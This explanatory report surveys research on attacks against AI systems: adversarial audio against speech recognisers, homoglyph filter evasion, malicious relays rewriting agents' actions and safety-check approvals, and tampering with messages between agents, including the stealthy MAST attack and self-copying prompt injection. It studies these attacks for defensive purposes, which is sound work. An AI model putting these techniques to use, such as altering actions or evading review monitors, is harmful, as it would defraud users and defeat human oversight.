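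The noise raised the error rate of HuBERT, a recogniser not used to train the attack, to as much as 19%. HuBERT is similar in design to the original target, Wav2Vec 2.0. The attack had almost no effect on Whisper-small, which has a different design. Xie and colleagues did not test the attack over the air, and it can only garble a transcript, not insert words the attacker chooses.

Attacks on unknown models can succeed more often when the attacker controls all of the speech. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) reports a 98% success rate without access to a model's internals, using a speech synthesiser to generate natural-sounding speech that the recogniser gets wrong. This method is useful for testing, but less useful against a live speaker whose words the attacker can't control. *DUAP* (2026) notes that some attacks have also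 fooled commercial recognisers, but that they need a new computation for each recording, which makes them hard to use in real time. None of these studies shows an attacker putting a chosen sentence into an unknown recogniser's transcript during live speech.

### Translation and text filters

A mistranslation can do more harm than a wrong transcript because the recipient often can't understand the original. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to put a particular misleading or offensive phrase into the translation. The attacker could alter an existing recording or create a separate sound that the system translates as the phrase. The most ambitious attack must still work when the audio is played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone at an international conference.

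An attacker can also change which task the AI performs. Whisper can either transcribe speech or translate it into English, depending on a setting. According to Liu and colleagues, Raina and Gales found in 2024 that a short sound added before the speech could override this setting, so that Whisper translated when it should have transcribed. The same sound worked on different recordings and did not need exact timing, but Raina and Gales showed this only with digital files.

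Written text is harder to change by a small amount, because there is nothing halfway between an "a" and a "b". Attackers therefore usually limit how many characters or words they change, or how different the text looks. One method replaces a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, but software treats them as different characters. A filter that searches for an exact word will miss the altered version, and a language model or translation system may split the word into unfamiliar tokens and misread it. Invisible characters inside a word can have the same effect, as in the loan advertisements that hid the word "funding" from spam filters.

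Software can undo many of these changes before a model reads the text by converting look-alikes to a standard letter and removing invisible characters. Doing this to all text would corrupt Russian, which is written in Cyrillic letters, and Persian, which uses an invisible character to separate parts of words. Flagging words that mix two alphabets is safer, though it will still catch some harmless product names. These defences don't help if the attacker replaces a word with an ordinary synonym that the model misreads.

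### Neural networks in radio transmission

Perturbations to the radio signal that carries a message may also become a problem. A phone normally converts a message into bits and adds extra bits so that the receiver can correct errors. In semantic communication, a neural network called an encoder instead converts an image or sentence into a short list of numbers that represents what the receiver needs. The phone transmits these numbers, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the content or identifies what it shows. This is still mostly a research topic, but the first technical report on 6G from the standards body 3GPP includes two uses for it, according to *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

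*Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022), an early study, found that an attacker could change the meaning of a transmitted image even when the reconstructed image stayed close to the original. A check that only compares the two images could therefore miss the attack.

Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener (2026), in *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay*, simulated a radio relay, a station between the sender and receiver that processes the signal and sends it on. The receiver had to sort small photographs into ten categories. A relay working as intended raised the receiver's accuracy by up to 42 percentage points, but a malicious one reduced accuracy by up to 89.42% relative to the same system without an attack. At that maximum, a receiver that normally identified 80% of the photographs would identify about 8.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

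The dishonest relay uses a small neural network to compute each perturbation in one step, so the attack may be fast enough for live traffic. However, the attacker needs full knowledge of the receiver's decoder to train this network. The researchers tested the attack only on a simulated radio channel, and the attacker does not choose which errors it causes.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion. For small perturbations, they derive a lower bound on the power ρ that an attacker needs:

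ρ ≥ (√D₁ − √D₀)² / G²

D₀ is the average distortion of the received content without an attack, and D₁ is the distortion the attacker wants. G limits how strongly the decoder's output can react to a change in the signal. Developers train these decoders on noisy signals, which tends to keep G small. Halving G quadruples the minimum power the attacker needs. In the experiments, attackers needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power as against a conventional system to cause the same distortion.

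These findings are consistent. The bound concerns the difference between the content sent and the content received, whereas the relay study measures whether the receiver identifies a photograph correctly. The 2022 study had already shown that the meaning can change while the difference in content stays small. The attackers' positions also differ, since a relay sends part of the signal itself and doesn't have to interfere with someone else's transmission. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) warns that a system that copes with random noise may still fail against an attacker. The warning is sensible, although training on noise does make some attacks harder.

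Some studies assume an attacker with even better access. *Where to Defend?* (2026) adds perturbations between the layers of the transmitting network, so the attacker must already have broken into the device or its software. Success rates from such a test are weak evidence of what an outsider with a radio transmitter could do.

### Replacing an account number during a call

If a bakery receives an email giving new bank details for a flour mill, its bookkeeper may sensibly phone the mill to check them. But an attacker who intercepts the call could change the account number as the mill's owner reads it out. In February 2024, Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls* reported that IBM had demonstrated this kind of attack in a staged conversation.

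*Audio-jacking*, by IBM's Chenta Lee, describes a program that converts each sentence of a call to text and passes it to a language model. If the sentence contains an account number, the model replaces the number and a speech synthesiser reads out the new sentence in a clone of the speaker's voice. Otherwise, the listener hears the original audio. Lee writes that three seconds of someone's speech are enough to make the clone. Since most of the call is genuine, the listener has little fake speech to notice.

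The replacement took a few seconds, and the program covered the delay by having the cloned voice ask for a moment to look up the number. Lee expected more powerful local hardware to remove most of the delay. The clone's quality was another weakness, because the cloned voice had to match the speaker's tone and speed.

This attack doesn't need an adversarial perturbation, because the speech recogniser and the language model both work correctly. The hard part is getting into the call. Lee suggests an attacker could use malware on a victim's phone or a compromised internet phone service, or could call both people and connect them. Biometric Update's *Audio cloning can take over a phone call in real time* also describes a different kind of fraud in Hong Kong, where an employee transferred US$25 million after a virtual meeting in which the other participants were deepfakes of senior managers. An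 employee might catch a fake manager by asking a question that only the real one could answer, but this wouldn't expose IBM's attack, because the real person is on the line and would answer correctly.

Lee's demonstration shows that the parts work together, but he gave no success rate and didn't test whether unsuspecting people would notice the alteration. He advises callers to paraphrase and repeat important details. This would expose a crude program, but a better one could also alter the repetition. If the bookkeeper read back the false number, the program could replace it with the real one before the mill's owner heard it. A second call over a different phone service would be safer, provided the attacker doesn't control the bookkeeper's phone.

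### Why signs of AI editing don't prove an attack

A detector that checks for synthetic speech would have difficulty protecting the bookkeeper, because legitimate calls now contain it too. *Navigating Real and Fake in the Era of Advanced Generative AI* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) discusses NVIDIA Maxine, a system for video calls that can translate speech in real time, convert the voice, match the speaker's lips to the translation, and adjust their eyes so that they seem to look at the listener. Criminals use similar methods to make deepfakes.

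Most deepfake detectors learn from examples labelled "real" or "fake". If developers label calls enhanced by Maxine as fake, the detector will raise an alarm whenever an honest person uses the translator. If they label the calls as real, an attacker who takes over Maxine can produce malicious video that the detector accepts. Nguyen and colleagues also expect the "real" label to make the two categories harder to distinguish, because both would then contain much the same technical traces. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often either error occurs, but more training data alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

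Adversarial perturbations also have legitimate uses. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses them to protect speakers from commercial transcription software. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) adds them to a radio signal so that an eavesdropper's model misreads it while the intended receiver's accuracy falls only slightly. A detector that found every perturbation would also flag people who use them to protect their privacy.

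Liu and colleagues suggest detecting GhostPrefix by looking for unusual sounds at the start of a recording, but they designed the attack to resemble the chimes and car horns that a detector should ignore. Comparing many recordings may work better, because an attacker who reuses the same sound leaves the same acoustic fingerprint each time. Liu and colleagues also found that adding short clicks or claps over the attack sound made it noticeably less successful. A transcription service could add such clicks without deciding whether a sound is malicious, though it would lose some accuracy on ordinary speech.

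For calls and video, Nguyen and colleagues recommend checks at every stage, including verification of the speaker's identity, digital signatures from cameras and microphones, and watermarks that record which AI system changed the content. They also want users to declare why they are editing the content. The declaration seems the weakest of these checks, since a fraudster can lie. The bookkeeper could at least use the signatures and watermarks to confirm that an approved translator had processed the call, but she would still need to compare the account number with what the mill's owner actually said to know whether it was right.

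## What can a relay between the user and the model change?

A relay (also called a router, gateway or proxy) can change anything in a model's answer before the user's software receives it, including the account number in a payment instruction. A dishonest relay operator can alter a correct answer after the model gives it, whereas an attacker who hides text in an email or distorts a recording has to make the model itself go wrong.

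### Why people use relays

Each model developer has its own accounts, prices and message formats. A relay gives a business one account for many models and can switch to another model when one is unavailable. *KeyPooling* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, handled about 2% of the world's language-model traffic in May 2026.

Other customers want a discount or live in a country that the developer doesn't serve. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, describes relays that hide their users' locations. The number of servers is 80,000 in the headline but more than 10,800 in the article's summary, so the trade is large but its exact size is unclear.

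To use a relay, the customer replaces the model provider's web address with the relay's in their software's settings. The relay has to decrypt each request to see which model the customer wants, and the answer also passes back through the relay, so its operator can read both without breaking any encryption.

A request may also pass through several relays. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets access from a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter. All three can read and alter the traffic, but the developer's settings show only the reseller.

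### One altered account number

Suppose the flour mill's invoice for £4,200 is genuine and names an account ending in 3302. The bakery's assistant sends the invoice to the model through a relay, and the model answers with the right account number in both the summary and the action field. The relay changes both to a number ending in 8159. The payment software receives a valid instruction and carries it out. If the software asks the bookkeeper for approval first, she sees the false number in both places and will notice the change only if she opens the invoice.

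*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer as a pair r = (x, c), where x is the text for the user and c is the action field. The model produces c, the relay delivers c′, and the user's software executes c′ without checking where it came from. The attack succeeds if c′ has a different effect from c while everything the user can inspect looks much the same.

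Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions, but this training affects only c. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not protect the bakery from the relay. The bakery also can't count on the model to detect the false number later in the conversation, because the relay carries the conversation history too and can restore the real number before the history reaches the model.

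A relay can also pass the request to a cheaper model than the one requested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one service sold access to GPT-5, but the answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. Such a swap could make the bakery more vulnerable to malicious email even if the relay never alters an answer, because models differ greatly in how often they follow planted instructions.

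### What researchers found in the relay market

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first systematic test of relays. The researchers bought access to 28 paid relays from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated test environment, executed every command that came back, and recorded what it did. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled.

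One paid relay and eight free ones, 2.1% of the total, did this. Liu and colleagues also planted login credentials for Amazon's cloud service in the traffic, and someone later used those that had passed through 17 of the free relays. They also planted the key to a cryptocurrency wallet containing less than $50, and one relay emptied the wallet.

Two of the nine injecting relays were set up to avoid detection. One began tampering only after 50 requests. The other altered commands only when the agent was running them without approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. The tests would have missed any relay whose trigger they never set off, so the real number may be higher. The sample also gives little evidence about whether paid relays are safer. With one injecting relay among the 28 paid ones, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, even if the researchers had chosen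 the relays at random.

The study shows that some relay operators are willing to alter answers. All its test tasks involved coding, so it has no example of a relay changing an invoice, but replacing an account number is no harder than replacing a command.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no confirmed injection in 3,332 answers from 20 relays. The relays, tested in November 2026, offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, had English-language sites and accepted ordinary payment methods. But even if 2.1% of such relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests instead of running an agent through a long session, so they could have missed a relay that waits for a valuable target.

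They did find other discrepancies. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them, but none did so in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed from the official model's in at least one comparison, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Such differences could come from a substituted model, changed instructions or stored answers, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

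An honest relay operator may also unknowingly send traffic through a dishonest relay. Liu and colleagues set up insecure relays as decoys, and other people soon routed live traffic through them, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of these sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so the researchers could have taken control of the user's computer by altering a single answer.

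### Ordinary corporate gateways

The 2.1% figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk to a company that sends its staff's requests through its own gateway. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* excluded enterprise and invitation-only relays, and drew most of its sample from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. A company also has little reason to steal from itself. But its gateway has the same access to plain text as other relays, so an attacker who breaks into it can do whatever a dishonest operator could.

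Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how a user with few privileges could become an administrator of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many companies use, and run code on it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Obsidian's researchers then demonstrated an attack on a developer using Anthropic's coding agent through the gateway. When the developer typed "hello", the compromised gateway replaced the model's answer with a command that gave the researchers control of the developer's computer. It also rewrote the information used in the safety check so that the command appeared to have approval.

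Criminals had already attacked LiteLLM by another route in March 2026, when they inserted malicious code into the software itself. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that this code had access to every request and answer on the affected systems. A gateway's owner therefore has to guard against malicious updates as well as intruders.

A reputable commercial relay also depends on the providers that run the models behind it. In November 2026, OpenRouter removed three providers. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the security company Dragos had sent about two million prompts with planted credentials to AI services and found signs of leaks at at least three providers. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Dragos tested for leaks, so its results don't show whether anyone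 altered an answer.

### How well the attack works

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on new-api, a popular open-source relay, using only their own accounts and traffic. Their relay changes the action field, then sends the altered answer back to the same model with instructions to reword the surrounding text but leave that field unchanged. This "polishing" makes the explanation fit the new action and keeps it in the model's usual style.

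The experiments used three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). Developers have since released newer models, but this matters less than it would for prompt injection, because the attacker does not have to persuade the model to choose the harmful action.

In the main test, a coding agent had to fix bugs in Django, a widely used framework for building websites, and the relay slipped a security flaw into each fix. Public tests checked whether the software still worked, and a hidden test checked whether it was still secure. The researchers could reliably insert a flaw for 12 of 18 bugs, which gave 60 cases across the five models. The altered code failed the hidden security test in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% without an attack. (No whole number of cases out of 60 gives 69.0%. It fits 40 out of 58, and the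 paper elsewhere mentions 58 altered Django fixes.)

According to the paper's introduction, the public tests still passed in these cases, but in its results table only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed them. The share that passed the public tests but failed the security test is therefore between 20.7% and 51.7%. Without an attack, 58.1% of fixes passed the public tests according to the table, or 61.0% according to the text.

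The result was clearer on APPS, a large collection of programming exercises, where 62.4% of the altered solutions passed the public tests and 99.7% of those contained the planted weakness. The tests missed it because they checked only whether the program worked. Similarly, the bakery's payment software would miss a changed account number if it confirmed that £4,200 reached a valid account but not that the account belonged to the mill.

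The attack also worked outside coding. Agent Security Bench is a set of tasks for agents in ten roles, and the relay redirected the agent in 89.1% of the tasks on average. The rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. In the banking tasks of another benchmark, AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

Luo and colleagues compare the relay attack's 89.1% success rate with 42.6% for direct prompt injection on the same tasks. As they later acknowledge, the two rates aren't directly comparable. A prompt injection has to get the model to take the action, and many attempts fail because the model's developer trained it to resist them. The relay writes the action itself. The higher rate therefore shows that the model's defences don't apply to the relay, not that the relay attack is better at overcoming them.

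The relay's failures are more surprising. The paper doesn't explain them, but it reports that the model refused in 34.1% of tasks on average. This and the 89.1% of tasks in which the agent was redirected add up to more than 100%, so in some tasks the agent was redirected even though the model had refused.

### Blocking the action before it runs

Software on the user's side can inspect an action before carrying it out. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences on artificial examples, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the detailed results.

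Their policy gate let the agent download only from approved websites and install only approved packages. It blocked all 1,000 malicious commands and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. Attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time, by putting their code on an approved website or by placing it on the computer beforehand, so that a harmless-looking command would run it.

The anomaly screening scored each command on features such as risky patterns and unusually random text. It caught 89.0% of simple replacements, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. It caught only 50.0% of attacks that swapped a package for one with a nearly identical name, and 50.9% of attacks that relays made only under certain conditions. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of simple replacements and almost none of the package swaps.

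The third defence is an append-only log of requests and answers, which means software can add entries but can't change old ones. After an attack, the log can show which sessions went through the dishonest relay, but it doesn't block anything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attackers can evade all three defences.

For the bakery, a policy gate could be a list of approved accounts. This may be harder to get around than a list of websites, because the attacker would need an account on the list. Anomaly screening seems less promising, since a false account number looks like any other. The detector would need a record of the account the mill normally uses.

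*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026) found much lower success rates for a similar policy gate. Fu, Li and colleagues wrote 400 malicious actions and injected each into three coding tasks. They tried four methods, from replacing the whole answer to generating a new one in which the malicious action fits naturally. Without an added defence, none of the four coding agents they tested blocked any of the malicious actions.

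That result held even in modes meant to be safer. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to prevent file changes, but it does this by instructing the model, so an action the relay inserts afterwards still runs. Some agents have a second model review each action, but in this study the review also went through the relay, which could alter the verdict. Fu and colleagues left out modes in which a person approves each action, so the study doesn't show how many attacks a careful user would catch.

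They then added two defences to Claude Code: a whitelist of approved websites and packages, and a review by a separate model that they contacted without going through the relay. The table shows the share of malicious actions that each blocked.

| Defence | Answer replaced | Action added | Explanation rewritten | Answer regenerated | Share of blocked actions that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
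| Whitelist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

Neither defence was robust. Qwen3.6-Plus did best overall but still missed about half of the malicious actions when the relay used a subtler method. Kimi-2.7 Code blocked a similar share of malicious actions in some of the results but was much more disruptive, because up to 53% of the actions it blocked were harmless. The exact rates may not carry over to other work, because the study used only three tasks and ran each combination once.

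The whitelist probably did worse than Liu and colleagues' policy gate because it faced more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues' samples were all downloads and package installations, which are what the gate checks. Fu and colleagues also included faulty code and theft of private data, which often involve no new website or package. The gate's 100% detection rate on a narrow set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a broader one.

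Detectors that examine content also did badly against Luo and colleagues' attack. With the false positive rate limited to 5%, a filter that measures how predictable text is caught 30% of the changes on APPS and 9% on Django. A prompt injection classifier caught 2% on APPS and 9% on Django. On AgentDojo, even CaMeL, which restricts what untrusted data can do, let 50.1% of attacks through after the researchers adapted the attack to it.

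### Can anyone detect the change afterwards?

Luo and colleagues' own results show that a statistical test can sometimes catch this kind of tampering after the fact, although their abstract states that nobody can. The test compares a relay's answers with answers from the genuine model and estimates whether both sets could have the same source. They set it at a level where it should wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, and it flagged 54.2% of the runs with polished answers. If the polished answers were indistinguishable from genuine ones, it would have flagged only about 5% of those runs.

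The signal is still weak, because the test misses almost half of the altered runs and a flag doesn't show which answer the relay changed. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 relays, of which 21 tamper with answers, as in Liu and colleagues' sample. The test would flag about 11 of those 21, along with about 49 honest relays. The flags might help the auditor decide which relays to investigate, but it would be unfair to accuse an operator on this evidence alone.

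The polishing also leaves a trace in token use, because it requires an extra call to the model, which roughly doubles the tokens used for that answer. A customer who pays the provider directly might notice this on the bill. But high token counts can have other causes. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and confirmed no injection at any of them.

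Neither method would help much with the mill's invoice. An account number has no writing style, so the relay can replace it without polishing the text or calling the model again. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes an inexpensive test for substituted models, which checks whether a relay's answers fit the advertised model or a mixture of models, but a relay could use the advertised model, pass the test and still change four digits of the account number.

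The bakery can also detect the change from evidence that the relay doesn't control. The mill's email is still in the bakery's mailbox with the real account number, and the payment instruction contains the false one. Simple software could compare the two before any money leaves the bank, as long as it runs on the bakery's own systems and gets the invoice directly from the mail server. This works because the model was supposed to copy the number exactly. When the model writes something new, such as code, the user has no original to compare it with, which is why Luo and colleagues want providers to sign the action field.

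## What happens when AI agents receive tampered messages from each other?

When AI agents work together, one altered message can introduce false information that affects everything the group does next. An agent that gets its information from another agent often has no original to check it against. In laboratory tests, attackers who controlled only the messages between agents often determined what the whole group produced. Their success depended partly on which agents could communicate with each other and which agent sent the last message.

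### Agents and the links between them

Researchers describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph, in which each point is an agent and an arrow from agent i to agent j means that i may send messages to j. A reply needs a second arrow from j to i. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls some of these links but none of the agents. The attacker can intercept a message m, change it to m′ and send m′ to the intended recipient. The attacker can't change an agent's model, instructions or memory, except through what the agent reads.

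This attack is more realistic when agents run on different servers or belong to different companies. If they exchange messages inside one computer, anyone who could alter those messages would probably control the computer already and have little reason to use this attack. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller's agent that arranges a trip with the agents of hotels and train companies. Google's A2A protocol, released in April 2025, is meant for this kind of cooperation. As with a relay, the attacker needs access to a point where the text is readable, such as a gateway between the companies.

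The receiving agent has few ways of noticing that a message has been changed. Developers give each agent a role in its instructions, and an agent often recognises other agents only by the names or roles attached to their messages. An attacker can leave these unchanged while rewriting the rest of the message. Yan and colleagues note that messages between agents often lack strong authentication and integrity checks. Agents are also supposed to build on each other's work, and making the bakery's payment agent reread every invoice would largely defeat the purpose of having another agent read them.

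### Agent-in-the-Middle

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker uses a language model to intercept every message sent to one victim agent. This model knows the group's task, but not which agents are connected or which models they run on. After each exchange, it judges how well its last instruction worked and writes a new one:

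Iₜ = f(Iₜ₋₁, Mₜ, g)

Here f is the attacker's model, Iₜ the new instruction, Iₜ₋₁ the previous one, Mₜ the messages just intercepted and g the attacker's goal. The victim then spreads the damage to the rest of the group through its own messages.

The researchers tested attacks meant to make the group either refuse its task or produce a particular false output. On multiple-choice questions, the false output was an answer four letters further along the alphabet, such as E instead of A. On programming tasks, it was code with an added function that scans the names of the user's files under the pretence of a safety check. By default, all the agents and the attacker ran on GPT-4o.

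They arranged the agents in four ways: a chain of three, a fully connected group of three, a tree of six with two parents and four children, and a group of four with random connections. In the tree, the victim was one of the children. In the other groups, it was the second agent.

The chain was the most vulnerable. On biology questions, with agents built in the AutoGen framework, the attack changed the answer in 93.1% of cases in the chain, 51.5% in the random group, 43.9% in the fully connected group and 40.7% in the tree. (The results for a second framework, Camel, are harder to interpret, because two tables in the paper give the figures for the tree and the fully connected group the other way round.)

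He et al. explain that a changed message in a chain affects every later agent, whereas agents in a discussion can challenge a strange claim. In the tree, the attacker lost control once the child agents had reported to their parent agent. These explanations are plausible, but the groups also differed in size, so how the agents were connected may not explain the whole difference.

The victim's position mattered at least as much. When the attacker targeted the third agent in the fully connected group instead of the second, the success rate rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly higher than in the chain. Extra connections help only if another agent can object before the group decides, and the third agent spoke last, so its colleagues had less chance to correct it before a separate model judged the discussion. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of a child raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%.

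The multiple-choice test probably makes discussion look more protective than it is. The questions offer only the answers A to D, so an attack that moves the letter by four always produces an answer that isn't listed, which gave the other agents an unusually good reason to object. On the programming tasks, the added function didn't interfere with the requested work, and the attack succeeded in 73.1% to 98.5% of cases, whatever the structure. A false account number is more like the added function, since it looks normal and the payment still goes through.

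The attack also relied on persuasion. Making the attacker's messages less forceful cut the attack's success rate in the fully connected group from 43.9% to 13.6%. Newer models have had more training than GPT-4o in ignoring planted instructions, so they might resist such messages better. This training would help less against a changed fact that contains no instruction.

He and colleagues then attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two open-source programs in which agents play the staff of a software company. They call these real-world applications, but they ran the programs themselves on test tasks. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when the victim played the chief executive or chief product officer. It succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, both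 of whom help write the code.

ChatDev was harder to attack because its developers specified the goal and expected output of each phase. An agent discussing what kind of product to build has little opportunity to add code. The success rates of zero also contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that the success rate was more than 40% in all cases.

### Why small changes are harder to notice

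An order to refuse a harmless biology question is easy to notice. In August 2025, Yan and colleagues presented MAST, an attack that instead makes smaller changes over several rounds of messages. A language model picks a goal that suits the agents' task and divides it into steps. In each round, the model chooses which agent to mislead and how, or leaves the messages alone if a change would look suspicious.

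To train the attacker's model, the researchers used a search method from game-playing programs. The method explores many sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones, while a second model estimates how much damage each move does. The researchers then trained the attacker's model to choose higher-scoring moves more often.

They also limited how far each message could change. Software can convert a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

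cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1. An altered message had to score more than 0.92 when compared as a whole with the intercepted one, and its subject, predicate and object had to average at least 0.80.

These limits apply to one message at a time. If an early change leads the agents to relax a rule, their unaltered replies will reflect the relaxed rule, and the attacker's next change starts from those replies. The conversation can therefore end up far from where it started, even though each altered message stays close to the one it replaced. A reader who checks each message separately sees only small, plausible changes, though comparing the last message with the first might reveal the shift.

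A harmful change can also leave the similarity score high. Replacing four digits of the account number in a long payment message would probably leave its embedding almost the same, but the money would go to a different account.

MAST achieved its goal in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases across six kinds of task and three structures. To measure stealth, the researchers had a Llama 3.1 model inspect the messages for anything malicious, irrelevant to the task or out of character for the sender. A higher score means that the model noticed less. MAST scored 67.5% to 82.6%, compared with 29.6% to 48.5% for the version of Agent-in-the-Middle that aims for a particular output and 12.1% to 31.9% for the version that makes the group refuse.

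The researchers also removed parts of MAST to see what each contributed. On a set of complex programming and research tasks, dropping the limit on subject, predicate and object reduced stealth from 78.6% to 53.6% but hardly affected success, so the limit mainly hides the attack. The training mainly makes the attack work, since success fell from 90.2% to 31.9% without it.

A tree structure like the one that resisted Agent-in-the-Middle may not resist an attacker who can tamper with several links. On five of the six kinds of task, MAST succeeded more often against a hierarchy, which resembles that tree, than against a chain or a group of equals. This is probably because MAST could switch targets as the work moved up the hierarchy, whereas Agent-in-the-Middle could reach only one agent's incoming messages.

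MAST's success rates are partly due to its freedom to choose a goal that is easy to reach. A fraudster who needs the bakery to pay one particular account doesn't have this freedom. Yan and colleagues report success and stealth separately, so it isn't clear how often an attack succeeded without the inspector noticing. They also don't give the inspector's false positive rate.

Each altered message also gives a defender another chance to detect the tampering. If an inspector caught a quarter of altered messages, and each catch were independent, it would catch at least one of five about 76% of the time. But an inspector that misses one carefully worded message will probably miss similar ones, so the real figure could be much lower.

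Neither study attacked a commercial service or intercepted messages between companies. This is common in the field. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. They gave the papers an average of 2.9 out of 5 for real-world applicability, the lowest of their four quality scores, and found 3.9 papers about attacks for every one about defences.

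### One false account number among five agents

The studies didn't test a group of five agents or a star network, in which every message goes through one central agent, but the graph still shows which agents could notice a false fact. Suppose the bakery uses five agents. A reader agent takes the account number from the mill's invoice, a payer agent sends the money, and the other three check the delivery, the budget and the due date. The real account number ends in 3302, and the attacker changes those digits to 8159 on one link.

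| Structure | Link the attacker alters | Agents that receive the false number | Agents that could see both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Reader to second agent | The other four | None |
| Chain | Fourth agent to payer | Payer | None |
| Star | Reader to centre | The other four | Reader, if the centre sends the number back |
| Star | Centre to payer | Payer | Centre, if the payer reports which account it will use |
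| Fully connected | Reader to payer | Payer | Payer, if a colleague repeats the real number; the others, if the payer states the false one |

In the chain, messages travel in one direction and each agent receives a single copy. The reader has the real number but never sees the number the payer receives. Even if three agents have seen the real number before the attacker changes it, they can't warn the payer. Adding more agents to the chain doesn't help, because each one relies on the agent before it.

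In the star network, the central agent can compare what it sent with what comes back. It is also the attacker's best target, because a false number sent to it will spread to every agent except the reader. If the central agent repeated the number to the reader before anyone paid, the reader could spot the change, unless the attacker also controlled the link back.

A fully connected group of five agents has 20 one-way links. If the attacker alters only the link from the reader to the payer, the payer may receive one false account number and three real ones. To keep the real ones from reaching the payer, the attacker has to control all four links into it, as Agent-in-the-Middle assumes. The other agents could still notice the false number if the payer states which account it intends to use before paying. Otherwise, they will find out too late.

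The attacker could instead take over the reader's four outgoing links and send everyone the same false number. The reader would see the other agents repeat a number it never sent, but the attacker could rewrite the reader's objections. The bakery would need another way for the reader to report the tampering, such as a direct message to the bookkeeper.

An agent that sees two different numbers may still choose the wrong one. If it receives three real copies and one false one, it may reasonably follow the majority, but an attacker can attach a convincing explanation to the false copy. The majority can also be wrong. If the reader copied the wrong number from a tampered invoice, all five agents would agree on it. Sending copies over several routes therefore protects a fact only if the reader got the fact right in the first place.

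### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can also spread a prompt injection through a group of agents without controlling any of the links between them. The attacker plants instructions for one agent to do something harmful and to include the same instructions in its output. A second agent reads that output, follows the instructions and copies them into its own. Security researchers compare this to a computer worm. Checking the sender's identity won't stop the attack, because each message does come from the agent named as its sender and nobody changes it on the way.

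The connections that help a group of agents notice a false fact can also help injected text spread. In a chain of five agents, the text takes four steps to get from the first agent to the last, but in a fully connected group, one agent can send it to all the others at once.

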